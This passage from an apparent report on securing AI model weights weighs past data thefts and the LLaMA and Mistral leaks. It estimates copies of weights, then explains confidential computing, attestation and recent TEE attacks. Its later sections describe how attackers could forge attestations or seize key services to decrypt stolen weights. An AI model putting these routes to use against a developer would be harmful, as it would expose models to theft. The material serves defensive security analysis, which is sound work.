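The explanation hasn't convinced everyone. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Elkind it was astounding that so much data could leave unnoticed, since most companies run software that should raise an alarm when large files are sent to unusual destinations. Some people suspected that an insider had carried the data out on portable drives, though Mandia said there was no evidence of this. If an insider did, the case would mainly be evidence for searching people as they leave the building, and would reveal little about network monitoring.

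HBO's attacker worked in a similar way, according to *United States of America v. Behzad Mesri* (2017), an indictment in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. It alleges that Mesri, a hacker based in Iran, took over accounts that HBO's staff and others used to log in remotely, and that he used them between May and July 2017 to copy files repeatedly to servers he controlled. On July 23 an anonymous sender emailed HBO about the theft and put it at 1.5 TB, which would average only 25 GB a day over two months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Iranian National* says the charges are only accusations, and the authorities hadn't arrested Mesri when they announced them.

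An intruder can often keep this up for a long time. A 2015 report by Mandia's company, cited by Elkind, found that companies typically took 205 days to discover a break-in, and that fewer than a third discovered it themselves. At 25 GB a day, a thief would have taken 5.1 TB after 205 days, more than three times the size of Kimi K3.

NVIDIA seems to have detected its breach much faster. It dated the intrusion to February 23, 2022, and said it strengthened its network soon after discovering the intrusion. But quick detection helps only if it comes before the data has left, and Lapsus$ still published stolen files within days.

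These cases show that size doesn't protect a file when nobody is watching the traffic. They are consistent with RAND's assumption, which was only that size makes a theft easier to monitor, because Sony's monitoring was poor. An audit from September 2014 found that the company had left one firewall and 148 other devices unmonitored for months. Sony also stored its most valuable files with few extra barriers. Sony's spokesman countered that the attackers' methods had made the exfiltration virtually undetectable, a view he attributed to Mandia. A theft from a company that monitored all of its equipment would be a better test of whether monitoring can detect a large exfiltration.

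### Whether a cap would have helped

None of the accounts mentions a cap on outgoing data, so the thefts took place on networks without the main defence that makes large files harder to steal. Under a cap of 50 GB a year, which is RAND's 5 percent applied to a 1 TB model, the Insomniac files would have taken 33 years to copy out.

A cap like that would have helped Sony less than this suggests. The attackers took terabytes, but much of the harm came from small files. The released emails of Amy Pascal, who ran the film studio, fitted in one 3.78 GB file, and another executive's took up 3.5 GB. An archive of 33.7 MB held about 500 passwords and other login details. Even at 50 GB a year, the attackers would have had both mailboxes in less than two months and the passwords within six hours.

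A thief who wants a model has no such choice, since a small part of it is probably useless. A spokesman for Mandia's company suggested that a faster response might have limited Sony's attackers to one terabyte instead of ten. Losing one terabyte would still have been a disaster for Sony. But a model's owner who stopped a thief after a tenth of the file might have lost nothing of value, unless the thief had compressed the model first. Past thefts therefore probably understate how well a cap can protect weights.

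An AI company that serves the public sends out large amounts of data all day, as a film studio does. If one of its sites sends out 1.8 TB of text a day, the estimate for Google's busiest recent quarter, a theft at the rate of the Sony theft, 200 GB a day, would increase traffic by 11 percent. At the HBO rate of 25 GB a day, the increase would be 1.4 percent, which could easily pass for an ordinary change in demand. Staff could still catch the theft by checking where the data was going, because stolen files sent to an unfamiliar server don't look like answers to customers. Detection would be much harder if the thief hid the data in the answers themselves.

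After the attack, Sony rebuilt its network on the assumption that intruders would get in again. According to Elkind, the company planned to keep as little information as possible on the active network and store the rest encrypted and offline. An AI company can do this with old checkpoints and retired models, but not with a model it is selling.

The attackers' skill limits what these cases can show about stronger opponents. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, though some security experts doubted it. Ed Skoudis, who teaches companies to defend their networks, rated the Sony attackers' skill as pretty average and compared them to students in his mid-level classes. Rhysida said that breaking into Insomniac hadn't been challenging, according to SC Magazine's *Insomniac Games leaks over 1.6TB of data in Rhysida ransomware attack*. On RAND's scale, such operations look closer to OC3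 than to OC5. They show that fairly ordinary attackers can take terabytes from poorly guarded networks, but how a leading cyber power would fare against a strict and well-monitored cap is still an open question.

### What the thieves could do with the files

Most of the stolen material was useful mainly for extortion. The HBO hacker demanded $5.5 million in Bitcoin and then $6 million. He claimed to hold scripts for the seventh season of *Game of Thrones*, and HBO had already broadcast two of its episodes when he sent his first email. Each new broadcast made the remaining scripts less valuable, so he had limited time to collect a ransom. Stolen weights also lose value, but over months instead of weeks.

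NVIDIA's files would have been harder to use. Lapsus$ claimed to have schematics and firmware (the basic software built into a device), and it published source code for the drivers that let computers use NVIDIA's chips. A rival could learn from such material, but couldn't turn a schematic into an advanced chip without a factory able to make one.

Press Start's *Marvel's Wolverine details, builds and a ton of sensitive data have surfaced* (2023) reported that the Insomniac leak supposedly included playable versions of the unfinished *Wolverine* game, for ordinary PCs and for the consoles that Sony supplies to developers. An unfinished game lacks much of what would make people buy it. The thief can't finish it without the studio's staff and tools, whereas someone who steals a model's final weights has the finished product.

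Finished films are the closest match to weights, because anyone with a media player can watch them. The attackers leaked five of Sony's films, four of them before release. The fifth, *Fury*, was still in cinemas, and people downloaded it more than 1.2 million times in four days, according to Steinberg and colleagues. Running a frontier model takes far more computing hardware than playing a film, so fewer people could use a leaked model directly. But anyone with the necessary chips could use it at once and offer it to others as a service.

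The film leaks also show how little an owner can do once copies are circulating. File-hosting services removed some of Sony's documents within hours, but people could still get them through torrents, which let downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Lapsus$ said that NVIDIA had broken into the group's machine and encrypted the stolen data, but that the group had a backup. NVIDIA didn't respond when asked about the alleged break-in, according to VentureBeat's *Nvidia admits data leak, doesn't say if it hacked back*.

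### Two leaks of model weights

RAND identified two leaks of advanced models, and both began with people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, in early March, someone posted the weights online as a torrent. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at 16 bits each.

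The Mistral leak followed in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model of about 70 billion parameters on a public website. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and blamed an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer. The file was quantised, and at 4 bits per parameter a model of that size takes up 35 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Mensch also said the copy carried a watermark, but this didn't stop people from downloading it.

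In both leaks, the recipients already had the file on their own machines, so nobody had to get it past the developer's defences. The leaks therefore don't show whether size slows a thief down. A much larger file would hardly have made a difference, because a recipient could upload 1.5 TB in about 33 hours over a 100 Mbit/s office connection.

What the leaks do show is how quickly the risk grows with the number of people who hold a copy. If each of N recipients independently has a probability q of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

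1 − (1 − q)^N

If one recipient in a thousand would leak a model, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent with 50 recipients and about 63 percent with 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a developer that shares weights widely has to trust the least reliable person who receives them.

The two leaks are a poor guide to what would happen to a closely guarded model. Meta had chosen to give LLaMA to outsiders and published its successor openly in July 2023, so the company evidently didn't see keeping such weights secret as a top priority. The developers of today's strongest closed models share their weights much less freely.

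### The thefts that nobody recorded

Four of the five thefts of other files became public because Sony's attackers, HBO's hacker and Rhysida announced their own thefts, and WikiLeaks announced the CIA's loss. Lapsus$ also publicised its theft from NVIDIA, although the company seems to have noticed the intrusion by itself. A spy who steals a model has an incentive to keep the theft secret, so that the victim doesn't investigate and improve its defences.

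The CIA's investigators wrote that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* adds that the investigators thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. The CIA learned of its largest known data loss from a website, even though an intelligence agency has more reason than most companies to expect spies.

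This can badly distort the public record. If extortionists and spies each carried out ten thefts, but nine of the extortionists' thefts became public and only one of the spies' did, extortion would appear to be nine times as common as espionage.

It also weakens the reassurance in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which knew of no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025. How much the silence is worth depends on how likely a theft would have been to come to light. If p is someone's initial estimate of the probability that a theft has happened, and d is the chance that a theft would have become public by now, then the probability after hearing nothing is

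p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Someone who initially put the probability of a theft at 20 percent and thought that nine in ten thefts would become public should now put it at about 2 percent. If only one in ten would become public, the probability falls only to 18 percent. The CIA's experience suggests that the lower chance of discovery is more realistic for theft by a capable state.

Failed thefts are also missing from the public record, which biases it the other way. A company that cuts off an intruder after 10 GB has little reason to publicise the attempt, and the intruder has nothing to sell. If there are many such cases, large files are safer than the famous thefts suggest. Nobody can calculate a success rate from a record that omits both undetected and failed thefts.

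## How many copies of the weights must exist

LLaMA and Mistral's model both leaked from copies that the developer had given to outsiders. A developer that gives its weights to nobody still has to make copies for its own use, and a thief needs only one. Some are stored copies, or master copies, which are files on a disk. The rest are replicas, held in the memory of the chips that answer requests. A company can keep the number of stored copies small, but the number of replicas has to grow with traffic.

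### Stored copies and replicas

A stored copy lasts until somebody deletes it, and the company can keep it encrypted. A replica is readable to anyone who controls its machines, unless the hardware supports encryption during use. It disappears when the machines lose power, but not always immediately. RAND describes attackers freezing a computer's memory with liquid nitrogen, then restarting the machine with special software to read what remains. A thief would have to recover data from every chip that holds part of the replica to get a whole model this way, which means at least twenty chips for Kimi K3.

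A company will probably keep at least one stored copy of the weights at every site that serves the model. One master copy could in principle supply the whole world, but machines fail and demand changes, so the company is always loading new replicas, and loading them from a distant copy can be slow. If a site had to restart 500 replicas of Kimi K3 after a power cut, and each one fetched the 1.56 TB file from a distant master copy over a shared 10 Gbit/s link, loading them all would take about a week. The site could fetch the file once and pass it from machine to machine, but keeping a copy on site is simpler and still works when the link is down.

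### Estimating the replicas of a popular model

Google publishes some of the best figures on demand for AI models. In July 2026 it said its model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute. Such counts mostly reflect computing effort, which The Decoder raised as an objection, but computing effort determines how many machines a service needs.

22 billion × 1,440 minutes = 31.7 trillion tokens a day

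31.7 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds = 367 million tokens a second

The number of replicas of one model is then:

replicas = tokens per second × the model's share of traffic × headroom ÷ tokens per second per replica

The last three quantities are assumptions. The share is uncertain because Google's total covers several models. Headroom is the spare capacity a company keeps for busy hours and broken machines. The speed of a replica depends on the size of the model, the chips and the kind of work. A replica can process all the tokens of a long question together but writes its answer one token at a time, so it processes input much faster than output. Each replica serves many users at once, and a company that wants quicker answers will put fewer users on each one.

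| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's share of traffic | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Tokens per second for the model | 37 million | 92 million | 183 million |
| Tokens per second per replica | 100,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Replicas needed for average traffic | 370 | 3,060 | 18,300 |
| Headroom | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| Replicas in total | 550 | 6,100 | 55,000 |

The high figure is probably much too high. At twenty chips per replica, running one model would take 1.1 million chips, about as many as the million that Google advertises its Virgo network can join across several sites into one supercomputer. Google also said in July that it was short of capacity, so it is unlikely to keep three times the machines it needs for average traffic.

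The total traffic for all of Google's products also makes the high figure unlikely. It had passed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. At the middle speed and headroom, that traffic would need about 82,000 replicas of all Google's models together. The high figure implies that a single model sold through the APIs needs two-thirds of that number. A range of 500 to 15,000 is more believable.

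Large customers account for many of these replicas. Google said nearly 500 of its cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. A trillion tokens a year is about 32,000 a second, enough to keep one replica constantly busy at the middle speed.

Traffic through Google's APIs grew by more than a third in one quarter, from 16 billion tokens a minute to 22 billion. The number of replicas would have grown as fast if each had kept the same speed, but developers keep making models cheaper to run. Google said in July that it had cut the cost of a response in AI Mode, which writes answers in its search engine, to the lowest level since launch. More traffic doesn't by itself require more stored copies unless the company opens a new site.

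The risk of theft grows more slowly than the number of replicas. Most of the 6,100 replicas run the same software on similar machines, so a flaw in one can probably be used against the others, and the extra targets are of little help to an attacker who hasn't found one. Adding a different kind of environment, with its own software, administrators and building, increases the risk more than adding another replica does.

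### Where the copies go

According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same four services offered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a group of older models. Anthropic's service and Amazon's also offered models fine-tuned for particular purposes, some of them by customers.

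The number of places that hold the weights may differ from the number of services on the list, because each service may use many data centres and a cloud company can pass requests on to machines that the developer controls. Where a cloud company runs the model itself, the developer depends on that company's guards, technicians and administrators to protect the weights. That company may also be a direct competitor. Google, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude while developing its own model, Gemini.

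Anthropic's protections aren't designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The definition doesn't specify whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. If a cloud company's administrators count, using another cloud company increases the number of such insiders.

RAND's SL3 has stricter rules for rented machines. The company would use a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud, and the machines that store weights couldn't also run other organisations' programs. Anthropic's list names the services but not the type of machine behind them, so readers can't tell from it whether those services would meet this standard.

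Government customers add more copies. Anthropic offers Claude Gov, a family of models further trained for national security work, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from an accredited network. These copies may well be better guarded than the commercial ones, but Anthropic has trained the models to refuse fewer requests, which could make them more useful to a thief. Anthropic also said in February that it didn't monitor how customers used them.

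Google needs other companies' clouds less because it has its own. In its July remarks, it said that Gemini models were used in YouTube and across its cloud products, and that nearly 90 percent of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used Gemini Enterprise. Such broad use requires many copies of the weights, but customers who send requests to Google's machines never receive the weights. Google didn't say how many data centres hold them.

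Running a model on several types of chip also adds stored copies. Google's cloud offers both its own chips and NVIDIA's, and its software lets customers move work between them. A model may need a converted version for each type, because chips differ in the number formats they handle well and in how much of the model each can hold. The conversion software must read all the weights, so the machines that run it need as much protection as the ones that serve the model.

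Research clusters and backups hold additional copies. Anthropic's inventory includes models it uses only for research or to produce training data, but it leaves out backups and training checkpoints because it covers only models in use.

A developer with one popular model might have stored copies like these:

| Purpose | Stored copies |
|---|---|
| Ten sites that serve the model, with one type of chip at each | 10 |
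| The original file from training | 1 |
| Backups | 2 |
| Research clusters | 2 |
| A government network | 1 |
| Total | 16 |

The numbers are illustrative, and a second type of chip at every site would raise the total to 26. Even so, there are only tens of stored copies, compared with probably thousands of replicas. A security team can know where every stored copy is and what it is for, but has to rely on software to keep track of the replicas.

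### Why one weak copy is enough

RAND points out that thieves can still steal the weights from a less secure copy, however well the company protects the rest. Suppose a company keeps its weights in five separate environments. Over a year, a thief has a 1 percent chance of success against each of four and a 20 percent chance against the fifth, perhaps an old research cluster that nobody has updated. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one theft is

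1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.8) = 23 percent

Making the four strong environments perfect would lower the overall risk only to 20 percent. Halving the risk at the weak one would lower it to about 14 percent, probably for much less money. A thief who can compare the environments will target the weak one, so a company's average security is a poor measure of how safe its weights are.

RAND recommends that companies centralise their copies at SL2, before they take on most of the more expensive measures, because many other kinds of control depend on keeping every copy on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems. A company has no access log for a copy on a server where nobody set up logging, and an egress limit doesn't slow a theft from a machine outside the limited network. A company that buys either control before finding all its copies could leave the easiest target unprotected.

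RAND's detailed rules for SL2 are looser than its summary suggests, because they allow untracked copies on internal servers. The company has to either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. Searching is weaker, because it finds a stray copy only after it has existed for a while and could miss a renamed or compressed file. RAND doesn't design SL2 to stop insiders, though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

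### Reducing the number of copies

RAND's SL3 rules limit the weights to a few central locations and require more than one person to approve each new full copy, so somebody has to justify every extra copy. Without these rules, people might make copies for convenience and forget about them.

Executives can't approve every replica in the same way. If a company restarted each of 6,100 replicas once a week, somebody would have to approve one every 99 seconds. Instead, people could approve each site and stored copy, with software starting replicas only on approved machines at those sites.

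Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, and it blocks outside cloud storage. Both controls make stray copies less likely. Neither limits how many authorised copies exist, and none of the ten notable controls in the company's February report sets such a limit.

Deleting old checkpoints can remove far more copies. A training run that saves its state every six hours for 90 days produces 360 checkpoints, and the weights in the last few dozen may be nearly as good as the finished model. During the run, the company needs the most recent ones in case of failure, but most of the others have little use once training ends. The company could delete all but a handful, keeping some that researchers may want for studying how the model's abilities developed and the backup it needs in case of sabotage.

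Deletion works only if it reaches the backups too. If the company has encrypted each checkpoint with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, instead of tracking down each file. This fails if somebody has kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy. RAND's SL5 forbids alternative ways of recovering keys, which would help make such deletion final.

Older models that are still on sale are harder to remove because customers depend on them. Some of Anthropic's older models still needed its stricter ASL-3 protections in February. A company could offer such a model through one service instead of four and delete the copies stored elsewhere.

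Restricting who may use a model reduces the number of copies only if the model has weights that no other model uses. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. If both use the same weights, every Fable replica contains the weights a thief would want from Mythos, and limiting access to Mythos does nothing to protect them.

### Keeping a model for internal use

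A developer can avoid most of these copies by never selling the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic didn't present the decision not to release Model 2 as a way to protect the weights, but keeping the model in-house would help protect them.

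Model 2 would be an attractive target. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Its lead on a broader capability index was much smaller, only about a month of progress by thezvi's estimate. A thief who wanted to speed up AI research would probably care more about the first result.

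An internal model needs no copies for customers' clouds or government networks, and the company may be able to run it on one type of chip at one or two sites. It still needs replicas for the company's own work. Axios reported that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, AI agents' work and data generation. If 3,000 people each processed 100 million tokens a day, counting their agents' use, the company would need about 230 replicas at the middle speed and headroom from the earlier estimate. That is about 4 percent of the number for the popular public model, though large-scale data generation could require many more.

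Heavy internal use also makes it harder to isolate the machines. RAND's SL5 requires an isolated network for weights outside production use, which would suit a model that a few researchers test occasionally. But a model that writes code all day has to exchange data with the company's code and its engineers' tools. To isolate such a model, the company would have to move much of its engineering work onto the same isolated network.

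## Protecting weights while they are being used

An AI company can encrypt every stored copy of its weights, but it has to decrypt them to run the model, because ordinary chips do arithmetic on decrypted numbers. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist but are far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private AI services, reports that one such system generates about 0.2 tokens per second, or about 42 minutes for a 500-token answer. Every machine that runs a copy of the model therefore has to work with decrypted weights, and a popular model probably has thousands of running copies.

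### From the stored file to the chip

A company normally encrypts the weights file and keeps the key in a separate key service, which controls who may use it. To start a copy of the model, a server fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights in its main memory and copies them to its accelerators, the chips that run the model. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out that a program on the server's main processor handles the weights before an NVIDIA H100 accelerator receives them. Protecting only the accelerator would leave the weights readable at that earlier step.

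| Stage | State of the weights on an ordinary server | Who could get at them |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file | Encrypted | Nobody without the key |
| Key release | Encrypted, while the key travels to the server | Anyone who can use the key service or change its rules |
| Main memory | Readable | The cloud company's administrators, an intruder who controls the operating system, or a person in the building with the right equipment |
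| Link to the accelerators | Readable | The same people |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Anyone who controls the software that manages the chip, for instance through its debugging tools |
| Links between accelerators | Readable | Mainly a person in the building, or an intruder on a machine at either end |

The AI developer Cohere says in its *Security Model* that, without special protection, whoever supplies a machine can read anything in its main memory. A cloud company has this access because it runs the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers.

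The key is a tempting target because it is small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits one rule in the key service and decrypts them, all without breaking into a machine that runs the model. An egress limit would still slow the removal of the encrypted file, but an attacker who already had the file would need to get out only the key, which is a few dozen bytes.

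### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing uses hardware to close most of these openings. The processor sets aside a part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory with a key that the operating system and hypervisor never have. It also turns off the debugging tools that could expose what happens inside. An administrator can still shut the TEE down but can't read its memory.

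The developer then needs evidence that the right program is running in the TEE. When the program starts, the hardware produces an attestation, which is a short fingerprint of the software signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Changing the program changes the fingerprint, so the fingerprint of a version altered to copy out the weights wouldn't match the expected one.

The key service releases the weights' key only after checking the attestation. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the program creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public key in its attestation. The key service checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with its approved list and encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key. Only the program in the TEE has the matching private key, so the host machine can pass along the encrypted key but can't decrypt it.

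The program can now decrypt the weights, but it still has to get them to the accelerator. Recent NVIDIA accelerators have their own TEE, with separate attestation and an encrypted link to the processor. A simpler design would give the weights' key directly to the accelerator, so that the processor only forwarded data it couldn't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the weights as unencrypted in the accelerator's private memory, while a benchmark of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips describes them as encrypted there. Either way, the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them.

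An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If a bug let an attacker run code inside the TEE, the attestation would still look valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting every party inspect the source code and having each compile it independently to check that the results match. The key service also has to reject old versions of the program. Otherwise an attacker could start a previously approved version with a known flaw, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

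The choice of where to keep the key involves a similar compromise:

| Location of the key | Advantage | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | Easy to set up, often with built-in checks of attestations | The cloud company, or anyone who hijacks the right account, can change the rules |
| The developer's own server | The cloud company can't change the rules | The developer has to build and defend the service, and connect to it over an outside network |
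| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | Hard to build, since some TEEs keep no data when they shut down |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require keeping the key inside the TEE. RAND also requires that the TEE resist physical attacks and run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed.

### The cost in speed

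*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares how models performed with confidential computing switched on and then off, on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators and an Intel processor. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the measured slowdown is small, but they also published the settings that performed badly.

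| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| A 72-billion-parameter model on one accelerator, patched software | Usually under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| The same model on eight accelerators, short answers | About 14% |
| An 8-billion-parameter model on one accelerator, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
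| Training on eight accelerators | 10 to 13% |

The arithmetic itself hardly slows down. Most of the loss comes from communication, and each command that the processor sends to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of generating text:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential computing, so this delay made it 50 percent longer. Bundling the commands so that the accelerator can replay them together removes nearly all of the delay. Encrypting the traffic between accelerators also reduces their bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent, which matters most for training and for models split in ways that need constant communication.

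A service with 6,100 replicas, the middle estimate for a popular model, would need about 190 more to make up for a 3 percent loss. A 39 percent loss would require 3,900 more, which few companies would accept. Loading also slows down, from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second for each accelerator. If Kimi K3 were spread over twenty chips, each would take 22 seconds to receive its share instead of 1.5, but only when a replica starts.

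These results may not carry over to the largest models. The biggest one tested had 397 billion parameters, a seventh as many as Kimi K3. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 TB of usable memory, slightly less than the 1.56 TB that Kimi K3's weights take up, so each copy of the model would need at least two servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, where they expect confidential computing to be harder.

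### How widely companies use it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell some form of confidential computing. The security company CENSUS tested an early version of Google's service with H100 accelerators and found that the basic attestation steps worked. But customers couldn't verify for themselves some of the firmware that the attestations depend on, so they had to trust the chipmakers.

AI companies have mostly promoted the technology as a way to protect their customers' data. Cohere, for example, offers a service meant to keep everyone involved, including Cohere, from reading a customer's prompts and the model's responses. *OpenPcc* lists Google, Anthropic and Apple as having TEE-based designs for confidential AI services. Protecting weights requires a separate design even on the same hardware, because the company has to control how the weights enter the TEE and make sure the program can't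 send them out.

The 2025 paper from Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out principles for such a design but doesn't describe a system in operation. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027, which its author expects to protect weights as well as users' data. There is little public evidence that any frontier developer protects the weights of its main models this way throughout its inference fleet.

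### Physical attacks

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, explains that a customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software or administrators, but does have to trust whoever houses the running machine not to attack the hardware. Since the cloud company usually houses the machine, the customer still has to trust that company.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that such attacks are much cheaper than many people had assumed. Each of the four below requires someone to install a small device in the server.

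| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of equipment | Access | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | About $1,000 | Physical access to a server | The signing keys behind Intel's attestations |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | $50 | Limited physical access, for example by an insider | Secrecy of data in one of Intel's TEEs, and AMD's protection against tampering |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel's signing keys on fully updated machines, and keys inside AMD's TEE |
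| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Intel's attestations and, in its default mode, the secrecy of protected memory; AMD's protection against tampering |

An earlier study put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) brought it below $1,000 with second-hand parts. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) say that someone could install the device for DDRop in minutes and do the rest through software. They suggest that a rogue technician could install it, or that someone could add it while the server was being delivered. A government could also compel the company to provide access.

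These attacks all targeted the main processor's protections rather than an accelerator's memory, and none of them stole weights. But breaking attestation could be enough to steal them. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel signing key and a genuine NVIDIA attestation from another computer to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. A key service that trusted this evidence would release the key to the weights. The thief could then decrypt a stolen copy of the file without reading terabytes out of a running machine.

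The thief might not even have to enter the developer's data centre. If the key service accepts attestations from any genuine Intel processor, a thief can buy a server, extract its signing key at home and use it to forge attestations. The developer can prevent this by accepting attestations only from a list of processors that it knows are in guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are already introducing such checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* also proposes that an attestation should come with proof of who has custody of the machine and proof that nobody has tampered with it. These checks should be easier for an AI company than for an open blockchain network, because the company already knows which machines run its models.

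The chipmakers mostly responded that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD has made at least one exception, releasing updates in December 2025 for a different flaw that attackers needed physical access to exploit, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

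Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it couldn't fix existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic, but notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack. The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards and technicians, but confidential computing gives a developer much less protection from a bribed technician than its name suggests. Intel's and AMD's current server chips also can't meet RAND's condition for SL4 and SL5 by themselves, because it includes physical attacks.

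### Attacks through software

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine, which makes them more useful to a remote intruder. In 2026, researchers disclosed Fabricked, which gives a malicious cloud host full access to memory that AMD's technology is supposed to protect and lets the host forge attestations. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. A second software-only attack on AMD's technology, *Mior* (2026), appeared in September and had much the same effect. A third, *SKYFALL*, lets software with high privileges recover some data from protected machines.

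Intel's technology has had similar problems. The paper TDXRay reported that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from how a protected program uses shared parts of the processor. Intel's own *TDXRay* (2026) says that programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines. Inferring a few secrets this way is also very different from copying terabytes of weights, but the key that decrypts them is small enough to be at risk.

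Attestation can also fail without anyone breaking the hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. A developer that sent the key to its weights over such a connection could face the same risk.

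Companies can often fix software flaws with updates, but not the weaknesses behind the physical attacks. Confidential computing still makes theft harder. An intruder who takes over an ordinary server can read the weights immediately, while one who takes over a protected server needs another flaw to reach them. A state that collects undisclosed flaws may well have one.

### Why weights don't fit in an HSM

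The hardware security modules (HSMs) that guard signing keys are more reliable because each performs only a few fixed operations. Engineers can therefore test every command an HSM accepts, and its software can stay the same for years.

A model needs terabytes of fast memory, which makes strong encryption harder. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier protection for personal computers covered up to 512 MB. That is enough for 16 million signing keys but only a three-thousandth of Kimi K3. To cover as much as 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to a simpler form of encryption, which made attacks like TEE.fail possible. According to *TEE Anchor*, the older protection resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow.

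The software that runs a model also changes often. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, patches to one popular program removed nearly all of a slowdown of more than a third, so a company has a strong reason to install such changes quickly. Each change alters the fingerprint in the attestation, and somebody has to audit the new version and withdraw approval from the old one. Repairs are also a problem, because technicians regularly have to open racks of expensive accelerators to replace parts, whereas a company can throw away a broken HSM and use a spare.

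In one important respect, though, weights are well suited to an HSM, because a model's users need only its outputs. RAND has proposed HSM-like devices that would hold the weights, accept prompts and return answers, but have no command for exporting them. Researchers who need to look inside the model would need a different arrangement.

The device could be a sealed rack, or a guarded room with a few cables leading out, instead of a single chip. A hardware egress limit on those cables would slow a thief who found a flaw inside. Thiergart and colleagues propose weight enclaves that resemble this. A sealed rack could also erase its memory when someone opened it, as some HSMs do. The company would lose one replica, which it could reload from a stored copy, whereas an HSM that erases the only copy of a key can cause a serious loss.

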